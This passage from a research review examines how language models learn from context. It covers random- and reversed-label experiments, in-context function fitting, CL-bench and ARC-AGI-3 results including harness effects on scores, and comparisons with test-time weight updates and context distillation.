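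Changing the labels in the demonstrations can greatly change a model's probabilities without changing its accuracy. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.95 to 0.6, the model still gives that answer. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore repeated the random-label experiment and measured the log-probability of the correct label. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine data sets, using every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt.

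Random labels made LLaMA-2 70B worse on all nine tests. The average log-probability of the right answer fell by 0.80 on news topics and 0.51 on film reviews, but by only 0.04 on one paraphrase test. With natural logarithms, a fall of 0.80 means the typical probability of the right answer dropped by more than half. Smaller models also did worse with random labels in nearly every case where correct labels had helped them.

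Kossen and colleagues give several reasons why Min and colleagues found so little effect from random labels. The earlier study did not measure probabilities, included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and used 16 demonstrations in most experiments, although random labels do more harm as the number of demonstrations grows. On some tasks the models may also have been close to guessing, in which case random labels could lower their accuracy only slightly.

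Kossen and colleagues tested a rule that no model could have seen by taking private messages two of them had exchanged and asking models who had written each one. Nearly all the models did better than chance. Pretraining may have taught them how writing styles differ in general, but they had to learn from the demonstrations which style belonged to whom. This is stronger evidence of learning than results with arbitrary labels on film reviews, because the models had no existing class for either writer.

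The models learned reversed labels less completely. Their accuracy on the reversed rule rose well above chance, but they remained less certain than with normal labels, and the difference levelled off instead of shrinking. Kossen and colleagues therefore reject the claim that large models can override what they learned in training. They disagree with Wei and colleagues partly about what counts as overriding, since a model can give the reversed answer most of the time and still be unsure of it. The largest model in the later study was also smaller, with 70 billion parameters compared with PaLM's 540 billion.

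The levelling off is hard to explain as simple Bayesian updating over two rules. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the reversed rule, and each demonstration is nine times as probable under that rule as under the normal one. After four demonstrations, the odds are about 6.6 to 1 in favour of the reversed rule, and dozens more should leave almost no doubt.

Kossen and colleagues also gave the models equal numbers of normal and reversed demonstrations, with either kind first. The models' predictions favoured whichever rule came last, consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding that earlier coin flips had less influence than recent ones.

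All the models in these label experiments date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models can do well on arbitrary labels at a far smaller size. In Gao and Gao's study, Qwen3-4B nearly always chose the right label when given six demonstrations per class. That task was fairly easy, so the result doesn't show that the model could pass the sentence-inference test that needed the largest PaLM model. The older results on reversed labels are a poor guide to current models, especially because instruction tuning changed the outcome so much.

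### Fitting numerical functions

A model can't recall the answer for a random numerical function, though it may have seen the same type of function before. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) gave 12 language models prompts with 50 demonstrations, each listing a few input numbers and an output, and asked for the output for a new set of inputs. It compared the models with standard statistical methods on the same data.

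In one problem the output depended linearly on one of three inputs. The mean absolute errors over 100 runs were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Given how the researchers drew the numbers, a typical output was about 40 in size, so Claude's error was well under 1% of that and GPT-4's was about 6%. Two leading models from the same period could differ sixteenfold in precision. The last two methods are relatively weak baselines for this task because both combine decision trees, which approximate a straight line with a series of steps and need many examples to do it well. The researchers also ran all the statistical methods with default settings.

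Nonlinear functions are a better test of breadth. Vacareanu and colleagues used three well-known benchmark formulas and, in case the models had met those in training, wrote new ones. One was a rising line with waves:

$$y = x + 10\sin\!\left(\frac{5\pi x}{100}\right) + 10\cos\!\left(\frac{6\pi x}{100}\right)$$

Eight of the ten most accurate methods on this function were language models. The language models struggled with functions computed by random neural networks, although they generally still beat simple rules such as predicting the average. Garg and colleagues' small transformer did well on such functions after training on them. The language models thus handle many types of function without special training, but do worst on functions least like anything a person would write down.

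Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, made the comparison more exact by drawing functions from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel $k$ sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together, depending on the distance $\delta$ between them. The study used a smooth kernel and a rough one, which for a length scale of 1 are proportional to

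$$k_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = e^{-\delta^2/2}, \qquad k_{\text{rough}}(\delta) = e^{-\delta}$$

The best prediction for a query is then

$$\hat{y} = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between demonstrations, $k_*$ those between the demonstrations and the query, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This is ridge regression with a kernel, and it served as the first reference learner. The second returns the output of the nearest demonstration. Given a single noiseless demonstration with output 1, at a distance of 0.5 from the query, the nearest-neighbour rule predicts 1. The Gaussian process predicts 0.88 if the function is smooth and 0.61 if it is rough.

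Akata and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, giving them up to 49 demonstrations. The models' errors fell as the number of demonstrations grew, generally approaching those of the Gaussian process and staying well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

The nearest-neighbour rule is easy to beat here, however, because the paper gives the function and the noise the same variance, 0.001. Copying even a perfectly placed demonstration has the same expected error as always answering zero, because the copied value includes noise. Beating the rule shows that the models don't just copy. Their performance also approaches that of the Gaussian process, which is much better evidence that they learn the function.

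Akata and colleagues are also impressed that the models did as well with four inputs as with one, but with four inputs the best answer is close to the average, which takes no skill to find. The 49 random demonstrations are so sparse in four dimensions that the nearest is typically about 7 units from the query, which makes it practically useless for functions with a length scale of 1.

### Measuring inductive bias from behaviour

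Many functions fit the same demonstrations, so a model's predictions also reveal its inductive bias. Akata and colleagues computed the Gaussian process forecast for each kernel and measured how probable the model's answer was under that forecast. For functions of one input, the answers were most probable under the rough kernel, even when the true function was smooth.

Akata and colleagues point out that this method favours rough kernels. Rough kernels give wider forecasts, which assign more probability to answers some way from the centre. For instance, an answer two units from the centre is about twice as probable under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 as under one with a standard deviation of 1. When they applied the method to the predictions of a Gaussian process with the smooth kernel, it wrongly identified those as rough too. After a correction, some of the models' predictions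 fitted smoother kernels better, but they still fitted short length scales best. The models therefore seem biased towards functions that change over short distances. Further training on smooth functions shifted their predictions towards smoothness.

Drawing the whole decision boundary gives a more direct picture. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, using pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, divided by a straight line into two classes labelled with the meaningless words "Baz" and "Rud". After giving Llama3-8B up to 200 demonstrations per class, they recorded its answer for all 10,000 possible pairs. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same order.

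Both methods reached similar accuracy at similar speed, but prompting showed two distinctive biases, especially with few demonstrations. The model tended to reuse the label of any demonstration that shared a number with the query. If (30, 80) was "Baz", it was more likely to answer "Baz" for (30, 10) as well. It also favoured boundaries near the diagonal, which separates pairs by which number is larger. When the true boundary was at 30 degrees, the line that best fitted the model's answers was too steep, and when it was at 60 degrees, the line was too shallow. Fine-tuning showed a weaker bias towards the diagonal. Comparing two numbers is common in ordinary text, so the model appears to have partly recognised a familiar task while learning a new one.

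The model could also follow the order of the labels instead of doing the task. When the two classes alternated strictly in the prompt, it gave every query the next label in the alternation, regardless of the query's numbers. Patterns that took eight demonstrations to repeat had little or no effect. An alternating list is easy to continue by copying, so induction heads might be responsible, though Confavreux and colleagues didn't test this.

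The similar accuracy of prompting and fine-tuning contrasts with Shen and colleagues' results on text, where fine-tuning needed far more examples than prompting. One explanation is that prompting needs fewer examples on familiar text tasks because the model recognizes them, and that recognition helps little with "Baz" and "Rud". The two studies also fine-tuned different models in different ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

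Fine-tuning made the model's activations cluster by label, while prompting kept more information about the individual numbers. The same two biases appeared in Qwen3-8B and two Gemma 3 models. On this task, several of the newer and larger models were less accurate than Llama3-8B and needed more demonstrations.

### Is it learning by a formal definition?

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard framework in the theory of machine learning. A learner $f$ receives examples drawn from a distribution $P$ and must then, with high probability, make few errors on new data. In de Wynter's version, the new data $E$ may come from any distribution $Q$ over the same inputs:

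$$\Pr\left[\text{error}(f, E) \le \epsilon\right] \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every } Q$$

The definition doesn't restrict how a learner works, so a language model and its demonstrations can count as a learner. Whether they meet the condition has to be tested by experiment. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but the argument shows only that the definition can apply to it.

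The definition also can't distinguish task learning from task recognition. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) had already applied a PAC framework to models pretrained on a mixture of hidden tasks. They prove that such models can learn those tasks efficiently from a prompt, but describe this as more about identifying the task than learning it.

De Wynter's experiments are unusually large, with 1.89 million test predictions for each of four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. Eight of the nine tasks had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros (parity) or whether one string is the reverse of another. De Wynter used arbitrary symbols in the data so that prior knowledge would help less, and mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned the rule should score about 95%.

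| Task | Average of the models, best prompt | Best single model | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find "abcabb" in a string | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 94% | 84% |
| Parity | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Check operations on a stack | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Recognise a reversed string | 61% | 77% | 72% |

The conventional methods (decision trees, nearest neighbours and small neural networks) trained on 2,000 examples. The language models' prompts contained at most 100, so the models did rather well for the data they received. Their accuracy was uneven, even on tasks that seem closely related. Checking a vending machine's final balance was fairly easy for them, but they averaged 16% at best when they had to calculate the balance themselves.

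The wording of the instructions mattered less as the number of demonstrations grew. Prompts with random words as instructions started with very low accuracy, but with more demonstrations they became nearly as accurate as prompts with sensible instructions. This fits learning the task from the demonstrations better than recognizing it from a description.

De Wynter's main criticism is that accuracy falls when the test items come from a different distribution than the demonstrations. It fell fastest for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, with an average slope of −1.4 as the test distribution moved away, compared with −0.4 for prompts containing only demonstrations. Even if these slopes measure the change from each of the five levels of shift to the next, step-by-step prompts lost only about six points in total.

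This fall is also doubtful evidence against learning. Ordinary PAC learning assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so de Wynter's version is much stricter. The conventional methods also did worse under the shift on every task except parity, so decision trees would mostly fail to learn by this standard too.

De Wynter attributes the weakness to autoregression, which means generating each token from those before it, mainly because the models and prompts became more alike as demonstrations increased. But all four models are autoregressive, so their similarity can't show that autoregression is the cause. None of them is newer than 2024. De Wynter also left out reasoning models, and conjectures that they would do better but still struggle with complex tasks and shifted data.

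Two other studies tested models on unfamiliar symbol tasks and got different results. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) reports that every Pythia model with more than 400 million parameters was nearly perfect at continuing a pattern of randomly chosen tokens, which rules out pure memorisation. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested popular language models on randomly generated artificial languages and found that they did worse than simple statistical language models. These results are compatible because continuing a pattern needs little more than copying, whereas the artificial languages require the model to work out new rules.

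### Prompts with hundreds of examples

How long extra demonstrations keep helping depends largely on how much the model has to learn from them. Min and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar tasks hardly improved with more than eight demonstrations. A few labeled reviews are enough for a model to identify the task as sentiment classification, and more reviews add little.

Learning a new boundary takes more data. Suppose a rule separates the numbers from 0 to 99 at an unknown point. With 20 random demonstrations, the closest ones on either side of that point are about 10 apart on average, and with 200 they are about 1 apart. Even a perfect learner can therefore keep improving for hundreds of demonstrations. Confavreux and colleagues adapted their number task from a 2024 study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which performance kept improving into the hundreds or thousands of examples. De Wynter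 notes that the 2024 study's main results come from a single model.

In de Wynter's experiments, seven of the nine tasks reached their best average accuracy with 50 or 100 demonstrations, the largest numbers tested. Some of the gain came from learning the answer format rather than how to solve the task. On a yes-or-no maze task, accuracy for prompts containing only demonstrations rose from 9% with two demonstrations to 77% with a hundred. Guessing would score about 50%, so many of the answers given after two demonstrations must have been in the wrong format, which de Wynter counted as an error.

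More demonstrations don't help if the model can't carry out the rule. Accuracy on the vending machine sums barely changed however many demonstrations de Wynter provided. Extra demonstrations may also fail to remove a bias. In Confavreux and colleagues' experiment, the pull towards the diagonal was still detectable with 200 demonstrations per class.

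## How well do frontier models learn from unfamiliar material in context?

Frontier models can learn a good deal from unfamiliar material, but their results depend on the task and on how much of their own earlier work they can still read. In a February 2026 test on unfamiliar documents, the best model solved 23.7% of the tasks. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games whose rules it had to discover, but at most 62.7% when the test software kept less of its earlier work. Unlike the prompts described so far, neither test uses lists of inputs and answers. Both let models write as they go, so the learning can extend over many forward passes.

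### Unfamiliar documents

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, a test with 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Each context consists of one or more documents and is about 10,400 tokens long on average. One might describe the laws and precedents of an invented country, and a task might ask the model to decide a case. Others contain a new programming language, a product manual or the records of an experiment.

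To make the knowledge new, experts invented it, altered real material, or chose subjects too specialised or recent to appear much in training data. When the researchers removed the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so it can't have been answering from memory. But this doesn't prove that everything in the contexts is new, because a task can also become impossible without the details of the case.

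Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements for each task, and a model solves the task only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.1 judges the answers. Ten models, all allowed to reason before answering, got these scores:

| Model | All tasks | Discovery and simulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 11.7% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 13.7% |
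| Kimi K2 | 17.6% | 12.6% |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 8.0% |

These models all date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

Dou and colleagues take the last column as evidence that models are worse at finding laws in data than at applying stated rules, but their finer breakdown doesn't quite support this. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, each higher than the model's overall score. The category's average was lower because the models did worse on tasks based on observational records and simulated environments. This category also has the longest inputs, and the models did worse as inputs grew longer.

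The strict scoring understates how often the models meet individual requirements, because one missed requirement fails the whole task. A model that met each of 17 requirements 95% of the time, independently, would solve only 42% of the tasks. In one task, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and tells the model to call a function that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual lists no such function. But its alternative omitted the compulsory airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or destination.

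### Rules the question leaves out

Such near-misses are common. In the runs reported in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. In 281 of the tasks it failed, it missed only one requirement. If it had met those requirements, it would have solved about 37% of the tasks.

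Zhong and colleagues attribute failures to rules that appear in the context but not in the question. For example, a user might ask the model to log anomalies in a stream of events, while a manual in the context requires the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" for a skipped event number. A model that notices the gap but describes it in its own words still fails. Of the requirements concerning such rules, the researchers could trace 95.5% to the context, but only 23.3% could be inferred from the question.

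Unstated rules seem to cause most of the failures largely because they are so common. They made up 75.3% of the missed requirements in tasks that failed by one requirement, but they also make up 71% of the requirements that the researchers could classify with confidence. GPT-5.1 met unstated rules slightly more often than requirements about content, 76.7% against 73.4%.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which GPT-5.1 first wrote out the rules that its answer would have to follow:

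| Procedure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 22.6% |
| List the rules, then answer | 26.1% |
| List the rules, answer, check against the list and repair | 28.1% |
| Answer first, then list the rules, check and repair | 23.7% |
| Answer, then reflect without a list | 23.0% |
| Answer with a list of rules from another task | 19.8% |

The full procedure also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 16.1% to 22.3% and that of the smaller Qwen3.5-27B from 14.1% to 19.4%. With twelve existing methods, including several for retrieving relevant passages, GPT-5.1 scored between 19.0% and 23.3%. Extra computation and finding the right passage therefore explain little of the gain. A small part of the gain may come from the example lists the model received from other CL-bench tasks, since it scored 26.7% without them.

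GPT-5.1 didn't always follow the rules it wrote down. Its own list covered 83% of the requirements it still missed. Lepori and colleagues similarly found that models formed an internal map of a word grid but then failed to use it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of two-dimensional, turn-based puzzle games with no document to read. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so solving a game by blind trial and error earns little.

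ARC Prize, which created the test, reports that people can solve all the games. Models have improved quickly since the test's release in March 2026, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (after a rescoring in April). ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July 24. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

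Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes its moves back. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward any notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history into a summary (compaction).

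With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The human median comes from tests with about 500 members of the public and counts only those who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but now says Astra has passed human parity on it. It doesn't claim Astra is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and are much simpler than the real world.

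The games in the main score are new to the model, but its developer knows their format because 25 games of the same kind are public. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can learn a new game of this type, but weaker evidence that it can learn other kinds of task.

### What the harness keeps

OpenAI had already shown how much the harness affects scores. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) looks for the cause in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out much of the game again at each turn.

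Keeping the reasoning and replacing the cut-off with compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score.

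Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort show the gap more fully:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

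Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the difference must come from what the model could read at each move. With the Standard harness, it has to predict which discoveries will matter later and record them in its notes, and anything it leaves out may be lost. The first row suggests that private reasoning isn't the only thing that matters. If the "none" setting turns that reasoning off, there is little to preserve, and most of the 61-point gain must come from how the adapter handles the rest of the history.

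The Standard harness score is better for comparing companies' models. The adapter score seems fairer for finding out whether a model can learn a game, because human players also remember their reasoning between moves.

### Learning in one pass and learning through text

Most of this report concerns what a transformer learns from its prompt in a single forward pass. A model that plays a long game does something more. It reads the current state and its notes, makes a move, observes the result and updates the notes. If $n_t$ stands for the notes and $o_t$ for the latest observation, the system repeatedly computes

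$$n_{t+1} = f_\theta(n_t, o_t)$$

with the same weights $\theta$ each time. The text serves as a memory, much like an LSTM's hidden state.

This loop can learn things that a single pass can't. For the earlier demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 5), least squares gives a slope of 2.4. A model that could take only one gradient step per pass, with a step size of 0.05, would use a slope of 1.2 and answer 3.6 instead of 7.2 for the query 3. If it wrote down 1.2 and read it in the next pass, it could continue to 1.8, then 2.1, and the whole system could get as close to 2.4 as needed with more passes.

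Astra's notes have a similar function. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Others list planned moves or what each control does. Once the model has written down a rule of the game, it can read the rule in later passes instead of inferring it again from hundreds of moves. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote search programs and simulators for individual games.

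High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore evidence about the system made up of the model, its notes and the harness. They don't show that the forward pass contains a general-purpose learning algorithm, because the system could learn broadly even if each pass learns rather little. Each pass might only need to do something modest, such as noticing that a block moved after a certain key was pressed. Even the "none" setting doesn't isolate the forward pass, because the model still plays over many moves and can read a record of earlier ones.

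However, longer reasoning doesn't always help. On CL-bench, raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and GPT-5.2 gained little or got worse on several kinds of task. Having the model write out the rules first helped more, which suggests that what a model writes matters at least as much as how long it reasons.

### Putting the same material into the weights

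A model can also learn new material through weight updates. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas found that taking one gradient step on a passage was a poor substitute for putting it in the prompt. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tests many small steps instead. After every 128 tokens of a book, the method takes one gradient step on the next-token loss, changing only part of the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers. The model can attend to only the last 2,000 tokens, and its weights are reset before the next book.

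These updates do improve prediction. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average loss fell from 3.093 to 2.922 nats per token. Giving the unchanged model 32,000 tokens of context hardly helped, with a loss of 3.091. But the updates didn't help models answer questions about text that they could no longer attend to. For long documents, Saka used longer chunks and compared three conditions on Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Whole document in context | Last 2,000 tokens | Last 2,000 tokens, with updated weights |
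|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | 39% | 11% | 12% |

RULER and BABILong test whether a model can find and use facts in a long text. Saka concludes that the updates adjust the model to a document's vocabulary and style without storing its facts, though this applies only to models that weren't trained to use such updates. Saka notes that other researchers report better retrieval after training models to use them on tens of billions of tokens.

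Training on demonstrations did not help either, as a 27-billion-parameter model scored 73% before gradient steps on four worked legal problems and 72% after. This is weak evidence about learning from demonstrations, because they may not help on this task even in the prompt. Another model, Qwen3-8B, scored 66.5% with demonstrations in its prompt and 69.0% without them.

Gradient updates added almost nothing to models in which most attention layers are of a type called Gated DeltaNet. These layers keep a matrix $S$ that maps keys to values. When a token arrives with key $k$ and value $v$, the error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Sk - v\rVert^2$ has the gradient $(Sk - v)k^\top$, and a gradient step of size $\beta$ gives

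$$S \leftarrow S - \beta(Sk - v)k^\top = S(I - \beta kk^\top) + \beta vk^\top$$

This is the layer's own update rule, apart from learned gates, so such models carry out gradient descent during a forward pass by design. But the descent improves recall of values from keys, which need not be the task that the user's demonstrations describe. Saka thinks these layers already make the adjustments that outside updates would add. The theory is plausible, though the main comparison is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, which may differ in more than their attention layers.

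### Stating a rule and acting on it

Saka also tried to store facts and rules permanently. After twenty passes over each new fact, Qwen3.8-27B could repeat the facts perfectly in their original wording. When asked the same questions in the usual chat format, it answered 30% correctly, compared with 80% when the fact was in the prompt. Storing 30 facts in Qwen3-4B cut its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 86.5% to 48.5%. About 24 of the 38 lost points came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from worse reasoning.

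Training Qwen3-8B on the text of a hidden rule about groups of three numbers taught it to recite the rule perfectly, but it still classified new cases at chance, scoring 0.50 where 1 is perfect. In context distillation, the model first classified cases with the rule in its prompt, and then a small set of added weights learned to reproduce those judgements without the rule. The distilled model scored 0.83, compared with 0.84 when the rule was in the prompt, and its ability to follow a different rule barely changed.

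Context distillation depends on in-context learning because it trains the model to reproduce what it already does with the rule in context. Training on correct answers, when they are available, can improve on that performance. On the legal problems, training on 1,024 labelled examples raised Qwen3-8B from 69.0% to 77.5%.

### The cost of training with helpful context

Training a model to use its context can also leave it with less knowledge of its own. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were about the question's subject. Models trained with more documents on the question's subject did better when the test supplied documents supporting the correct answer, but worse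 when it supplied no documents or ones supporting a wrong answer.

This happens because a model doesn't need to store as much information in its weights when that information is always in its context. The paper also proves that a longer context never increases the amount of task information the weights must hold to reach a given error, because a predictor can always ignore the extra text. The proof shows only that the weights could store less, and the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

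In small transformers trained on artificial tasks, this effect of demonstrations depends on the task. Training with more demonstrations made the networks rely on them more for simple bit and string operations, but made no difference for arithmetic with remainders. Uzunoglu and colleagues think that networks come to depend on demonstrations when reading them is a simpler solution than storing the rule.

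The paper calls this "context addiction" and measures it partly with demonstrations of a wrong rule, such as leaving a bit unchanged when it should be flipped. But a learner that ignored those demonstrations also could not learn a new rule that contradicts its training, such as the reversed labels in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Some of what the paper counts as a weakness is therefore inherent in learning from context.

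### Can context replace continual learning?

Continual learning means updating a model's weights throughout its use, so that it gains new abilities and keeps the old ones. Dou and colleagues describe learning from context as a compelling alternative. They argue that weight updates are expensive and can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. A suitable document in the prompt could instead make a model a specialist immediately. Saka's GSM8K results support the concern about forgetting.

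Behrouz and colleagues' comparison with amnesia supports the opposite view, because what a model learns from its context is lost with the context. Uzunoglu and colleagues also doubt that ever longer contexts require only more data. They trained models of up to 750 million parameters on books, using the same amount of text but different context lengths. Scores on language understanding and factual questions peaked with contexts of about 2,000 tokens and then declined. The test questions were short, which may partly explain why the best context length was so short, and the models were tiny by current standards.

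Saved notes partly answer the amnesia objection. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the public games after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written while playing them. The manuals passed on what GPT-5.6 had learned without changing either model's weights. However, the claim comes from Agno, a company promoting its own software. The manuals also covered the same games, so Gemini had much less to discover. Notes didn't always help. In Agno's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15 on its first run and 100, 94.81 and 100 on three runs that began with earlier notes.

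Notes still have to fit into the context, and CL-bench scores fell as inputs grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5's solve rate was over 20 percentage points lower with the longest inputs than with the shortest. An assistant that had worked at a company for years would have to choose which of its notes to read for each task, and it might miss one it needed.

Saka proposes keeping facts in an external store that the model reads when needed, and using context distillation to put general conclusions in the weights. The results for single rules fit this proposal. But Saka tested each rule separately, so the experiments don't show whether a model could learn hundreds of conclusions this way without losing earlier ones.
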